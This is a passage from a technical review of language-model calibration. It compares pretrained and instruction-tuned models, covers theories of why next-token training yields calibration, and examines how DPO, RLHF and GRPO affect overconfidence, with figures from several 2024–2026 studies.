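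The second version gives evidence about how much of the pretrained model survives tuning. If a simple layer can approximately recover the pretrained model's confidence from the tuned model's activations, much of that information is still in the network, even where the output probabilities no longer reflect it. However, the layer learns from the pretrained model, so some of the information may come from the layer.

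The approach seems to work poorly for models that reason at length before answering. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used the pretrained versions of five Qwen3 reasoning models to estimate how likely the reasoning models' final answers were. These estimates, including those for mathematics answers, did poorly on every model and dataset compared with sampling several answers and counting how often they agreed.

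### Errors that an overall curve hides

A model can have a perfect reliability diagram and still be miscalibrated on individual subjects. Suppose it answers 100 history questions and 100 law questions, all with confidence 0.70, and gets 80 of the history questions and 60 of the law questions right. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero and the best temperature is 1, but its confidence is 0.10 too low on history and 0.10 too high on law.

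Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for errors of this kind without deciding in advance which groups of questions to compare. They define the miscalibration at a particular input x as

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

where f is the model's confidence and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. A negative value means overconfidence. Each question has only one outcome, so they estimate δ by averaging Y − f over similar questions. A small network learns what "similar" should mean. It takes the language model's internal representation of each question and arranges the questions so that neighbours have errors in the same direction. A penalty stops it from isolating single questions, which would only fit noise.

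They applied this to 12 pretrained models on four datasets: MMLU, a harder version called MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA, and Anthropic preference data in which the model predicts which of two responses people preferred. In each of the 48 combinations, they found one overconfident region and one underconfident region. In 18 combinations, the worse calibrated region had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher than the overall figure, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average.

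A search like this will find some apparent pattern even in random data, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took six of the combinations and repeated the search 20 times with scrambled labels. For Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, the gap was 0.124 with the real labels and averaged 0.025 with scrambled ones. For Qwen3 8B on the preference data, the figures were 0.135 and 0.063. The pattern is real in both cases, but chance could account for nearly half of the second gap.

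Temperature scaling improved calibration overall but often worsened it on questions where the model was already well calibrated. In several model families, this unevenness grew with model size.

These were all pretrained models, so tuning can't be the only source of uneven calibration. A tuned model that still has errors of this kind after temperature scaling may have inherited them from pretraining, since tuning that only sharpened the probabilities would preserve them. A study would need to run the same search on the pretrained and tuned versions of a model to find out what tuning added.

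Biases towards particular letters can be hidden in the same way. Xiao and colleagues drew separate reliability diagrams for A, B, C and D on Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B and found that the errors differed between letters but largely cancelled in the combined diagram. Jin and colleagues also argue that a single number can't correct such differences. In their Mistral experiment, CALM had an ECE of 0.314 when all tokens shared one multiplier and offset, and 0.082 when each token had its own. The per-token version also lost eight points of accuracy, and Mistral's results varied so much between seeds that one pair of runs can't establish how much the extra parameters helped.

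## Open-ended answers and the theory of why pretraining calibrates

Fitted temperatures measure how far tuning has moved a model from calibration, but they don't explain why pretrained models are calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that calibration is a by-product of the next-token loss. Their argument covers both answer letters and answers a model writes in its own words. It also suggests which models and prompts should lack calibration, and the researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments.

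### Calibration over meanings

When asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". None of the token probabilities is the model's confidence that the answer is Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and group the responses that mean the same thing. The model's answer is the meaning of the largest group, and its confidence is that group's share of the samples. If 35 of the 50 responses amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.70. The model is calibrated over meanings if answers with that confidence are right 70% of the time.

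Multiple choice is the simplest case of this definition. Each letter is its own meaning and the whole response is one token, so with unlimited samples, each letter's share of the samples would equal its probability. With 50 samples, each share has a standard error of up to 0.07, which makes a calibrated model look slightly less calibrated than it is.

### How a miscalibrated model could lower its loss

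Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions it answers with confidence 0.70. It could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every response in the top group by 0.64 whenever its confidence is 0.70, then renormalizing. This would lower its confidence to 0.60 and reduce its average log loss on those questions by about 0.023. If training has already made every simple improvement of this kind, no such gap between confidence and accuracy can remain.

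The general version allows a different correction at each level of confidence. Let v be the model's confidence, and let the correction multiply the probability of every response in the top group by e^{τ(v)}, where τ is any function with values between −1 and 1. When the model applies a small fraction ε of this correction, its expected loss L changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(v)\,(v - R)\bigr]$$

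where R is 1 if the top meaning is right and 0 otherwise. If the model is calibrated, v − R averages zero at every level of confidence, so the rate is zero for every τ. If it is overconfident at some level, a τ that is negative there and zero elsewhere lowers the loss. The loss is convex in the size of the correction, so a rate of zero means that a larger correction wouldn't help either. A model is therefore calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss.

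On true/false questions, temperature scaling is one of these corrections, because how much it changes each confidence depends only on that confidence. A perfectly calibrated model therefore has a best T of exactly 1 on these questions. With four options, temperature also changes the ratios among the less likely letters, so a model that is calibrated only on its top answer may still have a best T other than 1.

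Correcting a small calibration error barely reduces the training loss. If a model has 0.62 confidence in its answers and 60% of them are right, lowering its confidence to 0.60 would reduce the loss by only about 0.0008 nats per answer. Training might well leave a gap of that size, so the argument explains why large errors are rare better than it explains why a pretrained model would reach an ECE of 0.007, as GPT-4 did.

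### Foreseeing the answer

A language model can adjust the probability of a whole response only by changing the probability of each token as it generates the response. This requires some estimate of how the response is likely to continue after each token.

Suppose a model starts its reply to the question about France with "Paris" 40% of the time, "Rome" 10% and "The" 50%. Replies that begin with "The" end up naming Paris 60% of the time, so the model's confidence in Paris is 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.70. To lower it to 0.60, the model must multiply the probability of "Paris" by 0.64, leave "Rome" alone, and multiply "The" by 0.79, before renormalizing. The factor for "The" is 0.79 because 60% of the replies that start this way need the full correction. In general, the factor for a token is

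$$1 + (e^{\tau(v)} - 1)\,g$$

where g is the probability that the response will end in the top group if it continues with that token.

A model can easily make this correction if it can predict the distribution of its answers, and therefore v and g, before it writes them. It doesn't need to identify the right answer. With answer letters, g is 1 for the top letter and 0 for the others, and v is the top letter's probability, so the model doesn't have to predict anything in advance. Calibration therefore appears most easily in multiple choice.

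### Proofs and conjectures

Nakkiran and colleagues present the whole mechanism as a conjecture, because they have a full proof of only the first of its three steps.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of its confidence lowers its loss | Full proof |
| Pretraining finds any improvement that the model can easily learn | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker result |
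| The correction is easy to learn if the model can foresee its answers | Proof that a small circuit can compute it, but not that training would find it |

The second step is the least secure. Błasiok and colleagues had earlier proved a related result, roughly that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then fully minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from those corrections. Real pretraining doesn't fully minimize the loss, but the assumption requires only that it doesn't miss easy gains, which seems plausible for models trained on so much text.

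The relevant loss is the loss on new data, which may explain why image classifiers are often overconfident while pretrained language models are not. Developers of classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on held-out images has begun to rise, whereas developers of language models watch the held-out loss closely and stop before it rises. The image classifier that Guo and colleagues recalibrated fits this account.

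The questions researchers use to test calibration also differ from the pretraining corpus, and the argument strictly applies only to text like that corpus. Nakkiran and colleagues suppose that the corpus is varied enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on each test set. They expect TruthfulQA to be an exception because it targets misconceptions that people often write down. However, Anthropic's largest pretrained models were well calibrated on it when they could choose among lettered options.

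To be calibrated on several sets of questions at once, a model must also be able to tell the sets apart and correct its probabilities on each one separately. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found hidden regions of miscalibration in pretrained models, which are hard to explain with the theory. A small network could locate those regions from the models' internal representations, so correcting them seems to be an easy improvement that pretraining failed to make.

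### More than 650 experiments

The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, along with Microsoft's Phi-4, and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and those in SimpleQA were chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, which has school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which has mostly competition-level problems. Every prompt contained five worked examples that showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning before the answer (chain of thought). The researchers tested chain of thought only on the mathematics sets.

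For mathematics questions, a program could extract and compare most of the final answers. For the other questions, the chat model Qwen3 14B judged whether two responses agreed. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE, which replaces fixed bins with a moving average over nearby confidences.

| Model | Reply | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Phrase or sentence | Well calibrated |
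| Pretrained | Step by step | Underconfident |
| Chat | Phrase or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Chat | Step by step | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on harder problems |

Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters. Calibration was about as good for full sentences as for short phrases, even though the worked examples deliberately varied the wording. More accurate models weren't better calibrated, whereas in Anthropic's multiple-choice tests calibration had improved with size.

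The Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters each come in a pretrained and a chat version, so the three kinds of reply give six calibration errors per size on the competition problems. At each size, two of these errors were between 0.017 and 0.031 and the other four were between 0.10 and 0.95, as expected if only the pretrained model's direct answers were calibrated.

The largest calibration errors probably have a different cause, and a problem with the answer format is more likely than extreme overconfidence about mathematics. The chat model Qwen3 32B had errors of 0.077, 0.342 and 0.924 across the three kinds of reply. An overconfident model can have an error of 0.924 only if it is right less than about 8% of the time, which seems too low for a model of this size.

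Some chat models had low calibration error. On the same problems, Ministral 8B had errors of 0.017 and 0.020 with two of the three kinds of reply, and 0.138 with the third. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference tuning, but it doesn't rule out that a tuned model keeps the calibration it gained in pretraining.

Comparing Mistral 7B with two Zephyr models built from it best isolates the effect of training stage. One Zephyr model was tuned with SFT, and the other with SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained and SFT models were better calibrated. He et al. (2023) had found the same contrast with answer letters. The contrast also appears in sampled sentences, so the DPO model's overconfidence can't be just an artefact of reading its first token.

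SFT can still harm calibration, though, since Vicuna and the Tulu version of Llama were overconfident after SFT alone. The theory gives reason to expect calibration after SFT only on text similar to the SFT data. The first version of the paper's abstract attributes the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning, while the version that Nakkiran and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 attributes it to "instruction-tuning procedures". The broader wording fits the evidence better, since DPO involves no reinforcement learning.

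### Step-by-step reasoning

Chain of thought made pretrained models underconfident on mathematics, even though they were calibrated when they answered directly. The definition of confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer helps explain this. Suppose a model's reasoning reaches the right answer 60% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many different numbers. The right answer will almost always be the most common one among 50 samples, so the model's accuracy is close to 100% while its confidence is only 0.60.

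To correct this, the model would have to favour, from the first word, the lines of reasoning that lead to its most common answer. But it usually can't predict that answer until it has worked through the problem, so the correction is not easy to learn, even though it would lower the loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how well models could predict their own answers. They added a small set of trainable weights (LoRA) to each of five pretrained Qwen2.5 models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained these weights to give the model's final answer immediately, with probabilities matching how often each answer appeared in the model's 50 samples. They then measured the KL divergence between the predicted and actual proportions on 2,000 held-out GSM8K questions.

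The models that predicted their own answers well were also well calibrated. Most of the poor predictions and large calibration errors came from chain of thought, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between reasoning and answering directly. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, provides stronger evidence. When it replied in full sentences without reasoning step by step, it predicted its answers poorly and was also poorly calibrated. Testing how well a model predicts its own answers requires no answer key, so the theory can be used to predict where a pretrained model will be miscalibrated before anyone checks its answers.

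These results also complicate comparisons between pretrained and chat models. A chat model that reasons before answering may be miscalibrated because of the reasoning, the tuning or both, and one can raise its confidence while the other lowers it.

### The related argument about hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* contains a simpler argument of the same kind. It concerns whole pieces of text instead of answers to questions. Take all the strings to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose the model produces these strings 70% of the time, but they make up only 60% of the training text. Multiplying all their probabilities by a factor s and renormalizing changes the model's loss. At s = 1, the loss rises with s at a rate equal to the gap, δ:

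$$\delta = \left|\left.\frac{d}{ds}\,L(s)\right|_{s=1}\right|$$

Here δ is 0.1, so a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. A model that can learn such a simple rescaling should therefore end up with a small δ.

This is a much weaker property than a low ECE, because it concerns a single threshold. A model that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of zero despite having learned nothing about language. But the property is enough for the paper's main result, that a calibrated pretrained model must make some errors. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, its error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong.

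A model can therefore avoid these errors only by becoming miscalibrated in this sense. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of its training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the 2023 forerunner, concluded that good predictors may need post-training to reduce such errors. So moving away from the pretrained distribution can be an improvement. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions is still a fault, because a model can spread its probability over A, B, C and D without asserting anything false.

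The paper argues that hallucinations survive post-training because benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined give credit only for right answers, so guessing always has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". The paper proposes deducting points for wrong answers, as Plaut and colleagues did, and stating in each question how confident a model should be before it answers. This would teach a model when to answer, but it wouldn't by itself make the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters match how often those letters are correct.

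### Why RLHF and DPO leave wrong probabilities uncorrected

*Know When You're Wrong*, from March 2026, compares the training objectives. The loss used in pretraining and SFT equals the KL divergence from the data to the model plus a constant. The objectives used in reinforcement learning and DPO don't contain this divergence.

Rewarding right answers pushes a model towards certainty, while log loss does not. Suppose "True" is right 70% of the time and the model gives it probability p. Log loss pushes p up with strength 0.7/p and down with strength 0.3/(1 − p), which balance at p = 0.7. A reward of 1 for a right answer pushes p up with strength 0.7 and down with strength 0.3, whatever p is, so p rises towards 1.

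Popular reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO limit how far each update can move the model, but this only slows the process. With a typical setting, the objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a factor of 1.2 in one round, but fifty rounds could still raise its odds several thousandfold. A KL penalty can stop the movement earlier, but the stopping point depends on the reference model and the strength of the penalty, not on how often the answer is right.

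DPO looks more like ordinary maximum likelihood, because it minimizes a log loss. But it applies that loss to predictions about which response people prefer. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^{−u}). Only the ratios to the reference model matter. Suppose the preferred answer is B and the rejected one is C. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10 has the same loss on this pair as one that gives them 0.06 and 0.01, because B is six times as likely as C in both. The loss doesn't register that B's own probability differs tenfold.

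*Know When You're Wrong* adds that DPO must push a model towards overconfidence to predict preferences accurately. This isn't quite right in general, because the loss can have a finite best solution. Suppose 70% of people prefer B to C, and the data record all their choices. The loss is then lowest when σ(…) equals 0.7, so DPO's prediction of what people will choose is calibrated. But with β at 0.05, the value used in the paper's experiment, reaching that prediction requires the model's odds of answering B over C to grow by a factor of (7/3)^{20}, or about 23 million, so the model can be perfectly calibrated about the preference while almost certain to answer B.

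Developers could design a reward that scores the probabilities themselves, for instance with log loss, which would favour calibration, so the problem lies in the usual rewards rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

### What the objectives don't determine

The argument about the loss explains why overconfidence can persist after preference tuning, but it doesn't predict what form the miscalibration will take. An objective that ignores calibration could produce a model with sharpened probabilities, a bias towards option A, or confidences that have collapsed to nearly the same value.

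The equivalence between calibration and loss also holds for tuned models. If a chat model is miscalibrated, some correction of its confidences will lower its log loss. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that temperature scaling will be enough, or that the corrected confidences will be as informative as the pretrained model's.

The experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* only partly tests the paper's analysis, because it took a Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it further on 5,000 examples from each task. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135 after GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same question, and to 0.117 after DPO, even though the abstract says both methods degraded the model's confidence. ECE fell mostly because accuracy rose, by 2.4 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. The experiment therefore shows that GRPO and DPO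 failed to repair overconfidence as SFT did, which reached an ECE of 0.034, but it does not show that they caused the overconfidence.

The results for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, are more revealing. The paper sorts each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The table gives the accuracy of three of those groups, with average confidence in brackets.

| Training | Least confident tenth | Second tenth | Most confident tenth |
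|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 55.1% (0.939) | 64.5% (1.000) | 99.7% (1.000) |
| With SFT | 58.1% (0.607) | 75.2% (0.755) | 99.4% (0.990) |
| With GRPO | 59.9% (0.971) | 71.6% (1.000) | 99.4% (1.000) |
| With DPO | 58.1% (0.969) | 75.8% (1.000) | 95.1% (1.000) |

In the original model, nine of the ten groups have an average confidence that rounds to 1.000, but their accuracy ranges from 64.5% to 99.7%. Tiny differences in confidence therefore separate groups with very different accuracy. Heavy sharpening would produce this pattern, and a high temperature might make the differences visible again. GRPO changed the pattern little.

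DPO seems to have done more than sharpen the model's probabilities on these two-option questions. Sharpening alone would have left the answers in the same order, so the top tenth would have kept its accuracy, but that accuracy fell from 99.7% to 95.1%. The percentages imply 327 questions per group, so wrong answers rose from 1 to 16, too large a change to attribute to chance.

The cause could still be a limit of the measurement. When the paper's models judged their own answers, the researchers recorded only the 20 most likely tokens and counted any other token's probability as zero. If they did the same for BoolQ, a very confident model's list might often have included only one of "yes" and "no", giving a confidence of exactly 1. Answers tied at 1 can't be ranked against each other, so some mistakes could have landed in the top tenth by chance. The full logits would show whether DPO had scrambled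 the ranking or only pushed the probabilities beyond the range the researchers recorded.

*CATTO* (2026) describes more mixed damage after preference tuning, with overconfident wrong answers and underconfident right ones. Sharpening can't lower the probability of a model's top answer, so a fall in confidence on answers that were already right would be evidence that tuning did more than sharpen the distribution. But even a perfectly calibrated model gives many right answers with confidence below 1, so researchers would have to compare the same questions before and after tuning to identify such a fall.

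## A 2026 replication across five providers, with reasoning models

Müller and colleagues repeated OpenAI's GPT-4 comparison on open models and added models trained to reason at length before answering. The models came from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Qwen and Google, and the newest are from August 2025. The questions came from MMLU, ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to look up. Of the 25,316 questions, only 448 came from GPQA.

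The replication compares pretrained and chat models in five pairs, two from Mistral, two from Meta and one from Qwen. The other two providers, OpenAI and Google, have no pairs. OpenAI has not released pretrained versions of its open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and the researchers had to leave out Google's pretrained Gemma 3.

### One prompt and a forced letter

The researchers wrote four prompts, each with three worked examples. They chose the one with detailed instructions because it led models to put the most probability on the answer letters, averaged over pretrained, chat and reasoning models. Under this prompt, pretrained models put far less probability on the letters than chat models did. The pretrained models did better with the barest prompt, but with that one the reasoning models put only 0.09 of their probability on the letters, compared with 0.70 under the chosen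 prompt. Since the chosen prompt was not the best one for the pretrained models, it is unlikely to be the reason if they still come out better calibrated.

Müller and colleagues then used structured decoding to restrict the answer to A, B, C or D. This sets the probability of every other token to zero, which has the same effect as renormalizing over the four letters. It also let them obtain the probabilities of letters outside the 20 most likely tokens, which the software didn't otherwise return.

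The reasoning models reasoned before answering, and the researchers took the probability of the letter that followed the reasoning. Without structured decoding, Qwen3's reasoning model gave no usable letter on 6,242 questions, about a quarter of the total. Some of its reasoning also ran past the limit of 4,096 tokens. With structured decoding to force a letter and a limit of 10,240 tokens, failures fell to 58.

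The researchers treated Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral, differently because its reasoning often did not end. They cut it off at 4,096 tokens, added a sentence saying it was time to give a single letter, and read the probabilities from the next token. Magistral's results therefore come almost entirely from interrupted reasoning.

A forced letter can still be a poor measure of confidence if the model was about to write something else. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this, and it matters most for the reasoning models.

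### Polarization and the Mistral exception

Tuning made ECE worse in most of the model families. The plots also show how the confidences were distributed, which GPT-4's published curve could not. Many chat models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, so almost all their answers fall in the highest bin. The pretrained models' answers are spread over many more levels of confidence.

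Mistral's chat models were the main exception, so a chat model evidently doesn't have to be polarized. The exception probably reflects how Mistral trained its newer models in particular. The Mistral chat models in this test date from July 2024 or later, while the older Mistral 7B had the highest calibration error of the 15 chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested. Ministral 8B, one of the newer models, had also been well calibrated on some of Nakkiran and colleagues' mathematics problems.

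Calibration errors were much larger on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU. Müller and colleagues suggest that token probabilities capture uncertainty about recalled facts but become unreliable when an answer takes several dependent steps. For polarized models, a simpler explanation is the effect of accuracy on ECE that Yang and colleagues described. A model that is always 98% confident has an ECE of 0.10 on a test where it gets 88% right and 0.48 on one where it gets 50% right. GSM8K's school word problems are also harder in this format than they look, because a chat model has to choose a letter without first working through the arithmetic.

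### How a low ECE can hide the collapse

The same arithmetic can make a polarized model look good on an easy test. Suppose a pretrained model and a tuned model both get 95% of the questions right. The tuned model gives every answer a confidence of 0.97. The pretrained model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.99, and all of those are right. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.80, and 90% of those are right.

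| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.055 | 0.76 |
| Tuned | 0.020 | 0.50 |

The tuned model's ECE is just over a third of the pretrained model's. But its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes, whereas the pretrained model's mistakes are all among the answers to which it assigned a confidence of 0.80.

A model can also reduce its calibration error by being less confident overall. Scale AI, a company that runs model evaluations, found this with OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, where most leading models scored low. o3 had a lower calibration error because its confidences were more evenly spread, but its accuracy was not strongly related to its confidence. The models appear to have stated these confidences themselves, so the result illustrates the weakness of the measure but provides little evidence about token probabilities.

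Müller and colleagues therefore report AUROC and the normalized entropy of the bin counts beside each ECE. The entropy is 0 if all the answers fall in one bin and 1 if every bin holds the same number. If 95% of the answers are in the top bin of ten and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, it is about 0.13. A low value is a warning sign when accuracy is well below confidence. It isn't a fault in itself, because a model that is nearly always right should assign high confidence to nearly all its answers.

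### Would a temperature help a polarized model?

Müller and colleagues did not fit temperatures, arguing that it would be pointless because, once the gaps between logits are this large, their variation from question to question is mostly noise. This is a strong claim, and how much a temperature can improve calibration depends on whether it is true.

Temperature scaling can lower a model's near-constant confidence to match its overall accuracy, but it helps with individual questions only if the differences between the logits carry information.

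Suppose half of a model's true/false answers have a logit gap of 6 and the other half a gap of 12. Their confidences are 0.9975 and 0.999994, which look the same on a plot. If the model gets 75% right overall, the answers with the larger gap may be right more often, or both halves may be equally accurate.

| Fraction right at gaps 6 and 12 | Best T | Rescaled confidences | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
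| 0.60 and 0.90 | 7.0 | 0.70 and 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 8.9 | 0.66 and 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

In the first case, the temperature recovers useful differences in confidence. In the second, the differences it produces don't reflect accuracy, and a constant confidence of 0.75 would do slightly better, with a log loss of 0.56. ECE again ranks the two cases in the wrong order, so a study of polarized models needs to report log loss or AUROC after rescaling. It also needs the logits, or at least the log probability of the second choice, because the gap between the top two choices can't be recovered from a stored confidence that has rounded to 1.

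Evidence from other chat models mostly suggests that the gaps are not noise. Plaut and colleagues found AUROCs above 0.8 in overconfident models, and in the Qwen3 results on yes/no questions, answers whose confidence rounded to 1.000 still differed widely in accuracy. Müller and colleagues may be right about some of their models, and others can check this against their published confidence scores, as far as the stored precision allows.

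### Income predictions that nobody could be sure of

A model that is 99% sure of its answer to an exam question might simply know the answer. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, ruled this out by asking questions whose answers the prompt doesn't settle. They gave models ten facts about a person from US census data, such as age and place of birth, and asked whether that person earned more or less than $50,000 a year. People with the same ten characteristics earn different amounts, so a good predictor should often be unsure. A conventional statistical model trained on data from 1.5 million people was right 82% of the time.

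The test covered 160,000 people. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, renormalized the probabilities of the two letters, and averaged the results. This gave each person a score between 0 and 1 for earning more than $50,000. The AUC in the table works like AUROC, but it measures how well the scores rank high earners above low earners instead of right answers above wrong ones.

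| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned | AUC, pretrained | AUC, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

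Tuning raised the ECE of six of the eight models, but the changes were small except in the two Gemma models. The scores changed far more. Pretrained models gave nearly everyone a score close to 0.5, which was too cautious, while tuned models often gave scores close to 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B went from underconfident by 0.07 on average to overconfident by 0.22. ECE ignores the direction of an error, so it shows only a modest deterioration.

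These results also qualify the usual view that pretrained models are well calibrated. On this task the pretrained models were slightly underconfident, and a temperature below 1 would have improved their calibration. Tuning sharpened their probabilities much more than was needed.

Polarization persisted even when the model had very little information. Cruz and colleagues first gave Mixtral 8x7B only each person's place of birth and race, then added two more facts at a time. Both the pretrained and tuned versions became more confident as facts were added. But across these tests, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 for the pretrained version and from 0.16 to 0.41 for the tuned one.

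Despite this, AUC didn't fall for any of the eight models, and it rose for six. The tuned Llama 3 70B had an AUC of 0.86. It was right 69% of the time, and about 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so its AUC could not have exceeded about 0.75 if it had given only scores of exactly 0 and 1. It must still have made fine distinctions among its extreme scores, which is good evidence that large logit gaps can carry information.

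The tuned Gemma 7B is a more extreme case. It predicted a high income for everyone, with an average score of about 0.98, so its AUC of 0.84 comes entirely from small differences between very high scores. Temperature alone could not correct this, because dividing the logits by T cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it. The model would also need an offset against the answer "above $50,000". The bias is towards that answer rather than its letter, since the researchers averaged over both orders of the options.

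Asking for the probability that the person earned more than $50,000, instead of for an answer letter, lowered ECE for eight of the nine tuned models. GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05. AUC usually fell slightly. As in Tian and colleagues' experiments, the tuned models could express uncertainty that their answer letters didn't show.

### Tuned models judging their own answers

Anthropic's pretrained 52B model had given useful probabilities when it judged whether its own answers were true. Müller and colleagues tried this with 12 chat and reasoning models, which wrote much longer answers before judging them. For multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned about each option separately and reached a verdict on whether it was correct. The researchers then asked the model whether that verdict was true or false and read the probability it assigned to each label.

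In several models, the probability of "True" was nearly always close to 1, and overall it had no meaningful relation to whether the verdict was right. An earlier version of the paper suggests that the models were already committed to one line of reasoning before they were asked the question. The layout of the conversation may also contribute, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own.

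This replication is weaker evidence about tuning than the letter experiment. Müller and colleagues left out pretrained models because those models performed poorly on long answers, so the results can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of reasoning. The income predictions are a cleaner test for two-option questions because they cover both the pretrained and tuned versions of each model and involve no reasoning.

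Token probabilities over whole responses did no better, partly because one method in the benchmark multiplies the confidences of all the tokens. At 0.99 per token, a 500-token response gets a confidence of 0.007. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) averages over the response instead, and still finds that hedging words such as "probably" are a better calibrated guide to correctness.

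### Reasoning models split by provider

Among the reasoning models, the letter probabilities in gpt-oss and Magistral collapsed much as they had in chat models. In the others, Qwen3's reasoning model and two DeepSeek-R1 models, the probabilities stayed more spread out, and calibration was about as good as in the pretrained models or better.

Müller and colleagues connect this with how the models reason. gpt-oss and Magistral tended to settle on one option early, while the others weighed several options and wrote down their doubts. The others also wrote longer responses. In the long-answer experiment, responses to GPQA prompts averaged 1,754 tokens for gpt-oss-120b, 4,300 and 5,251 for the two DeepSeek models, and 6,827 for Qwen3.

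The letter's probability plausibly depends on how the reasoning ends. If the last line is "so the answer is C", the model only has to copy C, and it will do so with near certainty whether or not the reasoning was sound. The probability can still reflect some uncertainty if the reasoning ends with both B and C possible.

The differences follow the provider more closely than model size or architecture, so Müller and colleagues suspect that the training pipelines cause them. They present this as a hypothesis because they had no access to the training configurations. The comparison also covers only four independent training recipes, since DeepSeek made both of its models the same way, by fine-tuning a Llama and a Qwen model on reasoning generated by R1. One of the four results, Magistral's, comes from interrupted reasoning.

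Answer format could also explain some of the split. Before the researchers forced a letter, gpt-oss-120b gave no usable letter on 38 questions, compared with 425 and 914 for the DeepSeek models and 6,242 for Qwen3. Some of these failures happened because the reasoning ran too long. But if Qwen3 was often about to write something other than a letter, its forced letter probabilities might be spread out for that reason rather than because it was unsure of the answer.

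### Training on correct answers with GRPO

Much of the training behind reasoning models rewards correct final answers rather than responses that people prefer. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, makes responses more likely if their reward is above their group's average and less likely if it is below. Rewarding right answers this way pushes a model towards certainty (see the previous section).

GRPO uses a different reward from preference tuning, so overconfidence after GRPO is a separate finding from overconfidence after preference tuning, even though many released models have been through both. In the Tulu version of Llama 3.1 8B, a GRPO-type stage added almost nothing to the calibration error that SFT and DPO had already caused.

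In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using either GRPO or SFT. Some runs used 500 examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and others used 500 prompts from an OpenAI set that the model had to label safe or unsafe. They tested whether the effects carried over to new questions with OpenBookQA and XSTest, another set of safe and unsafe prompts. The table shows averages across the three model sizes.

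| Questions | Accuracy: start, SFT, GRPO | ECE: start, SFT, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0%, 76.3%, 79.8% | 0.226, 0.074, 0.187 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.3%, 86.9%, 91.1% | 0.123, 0.046, 0.077 |
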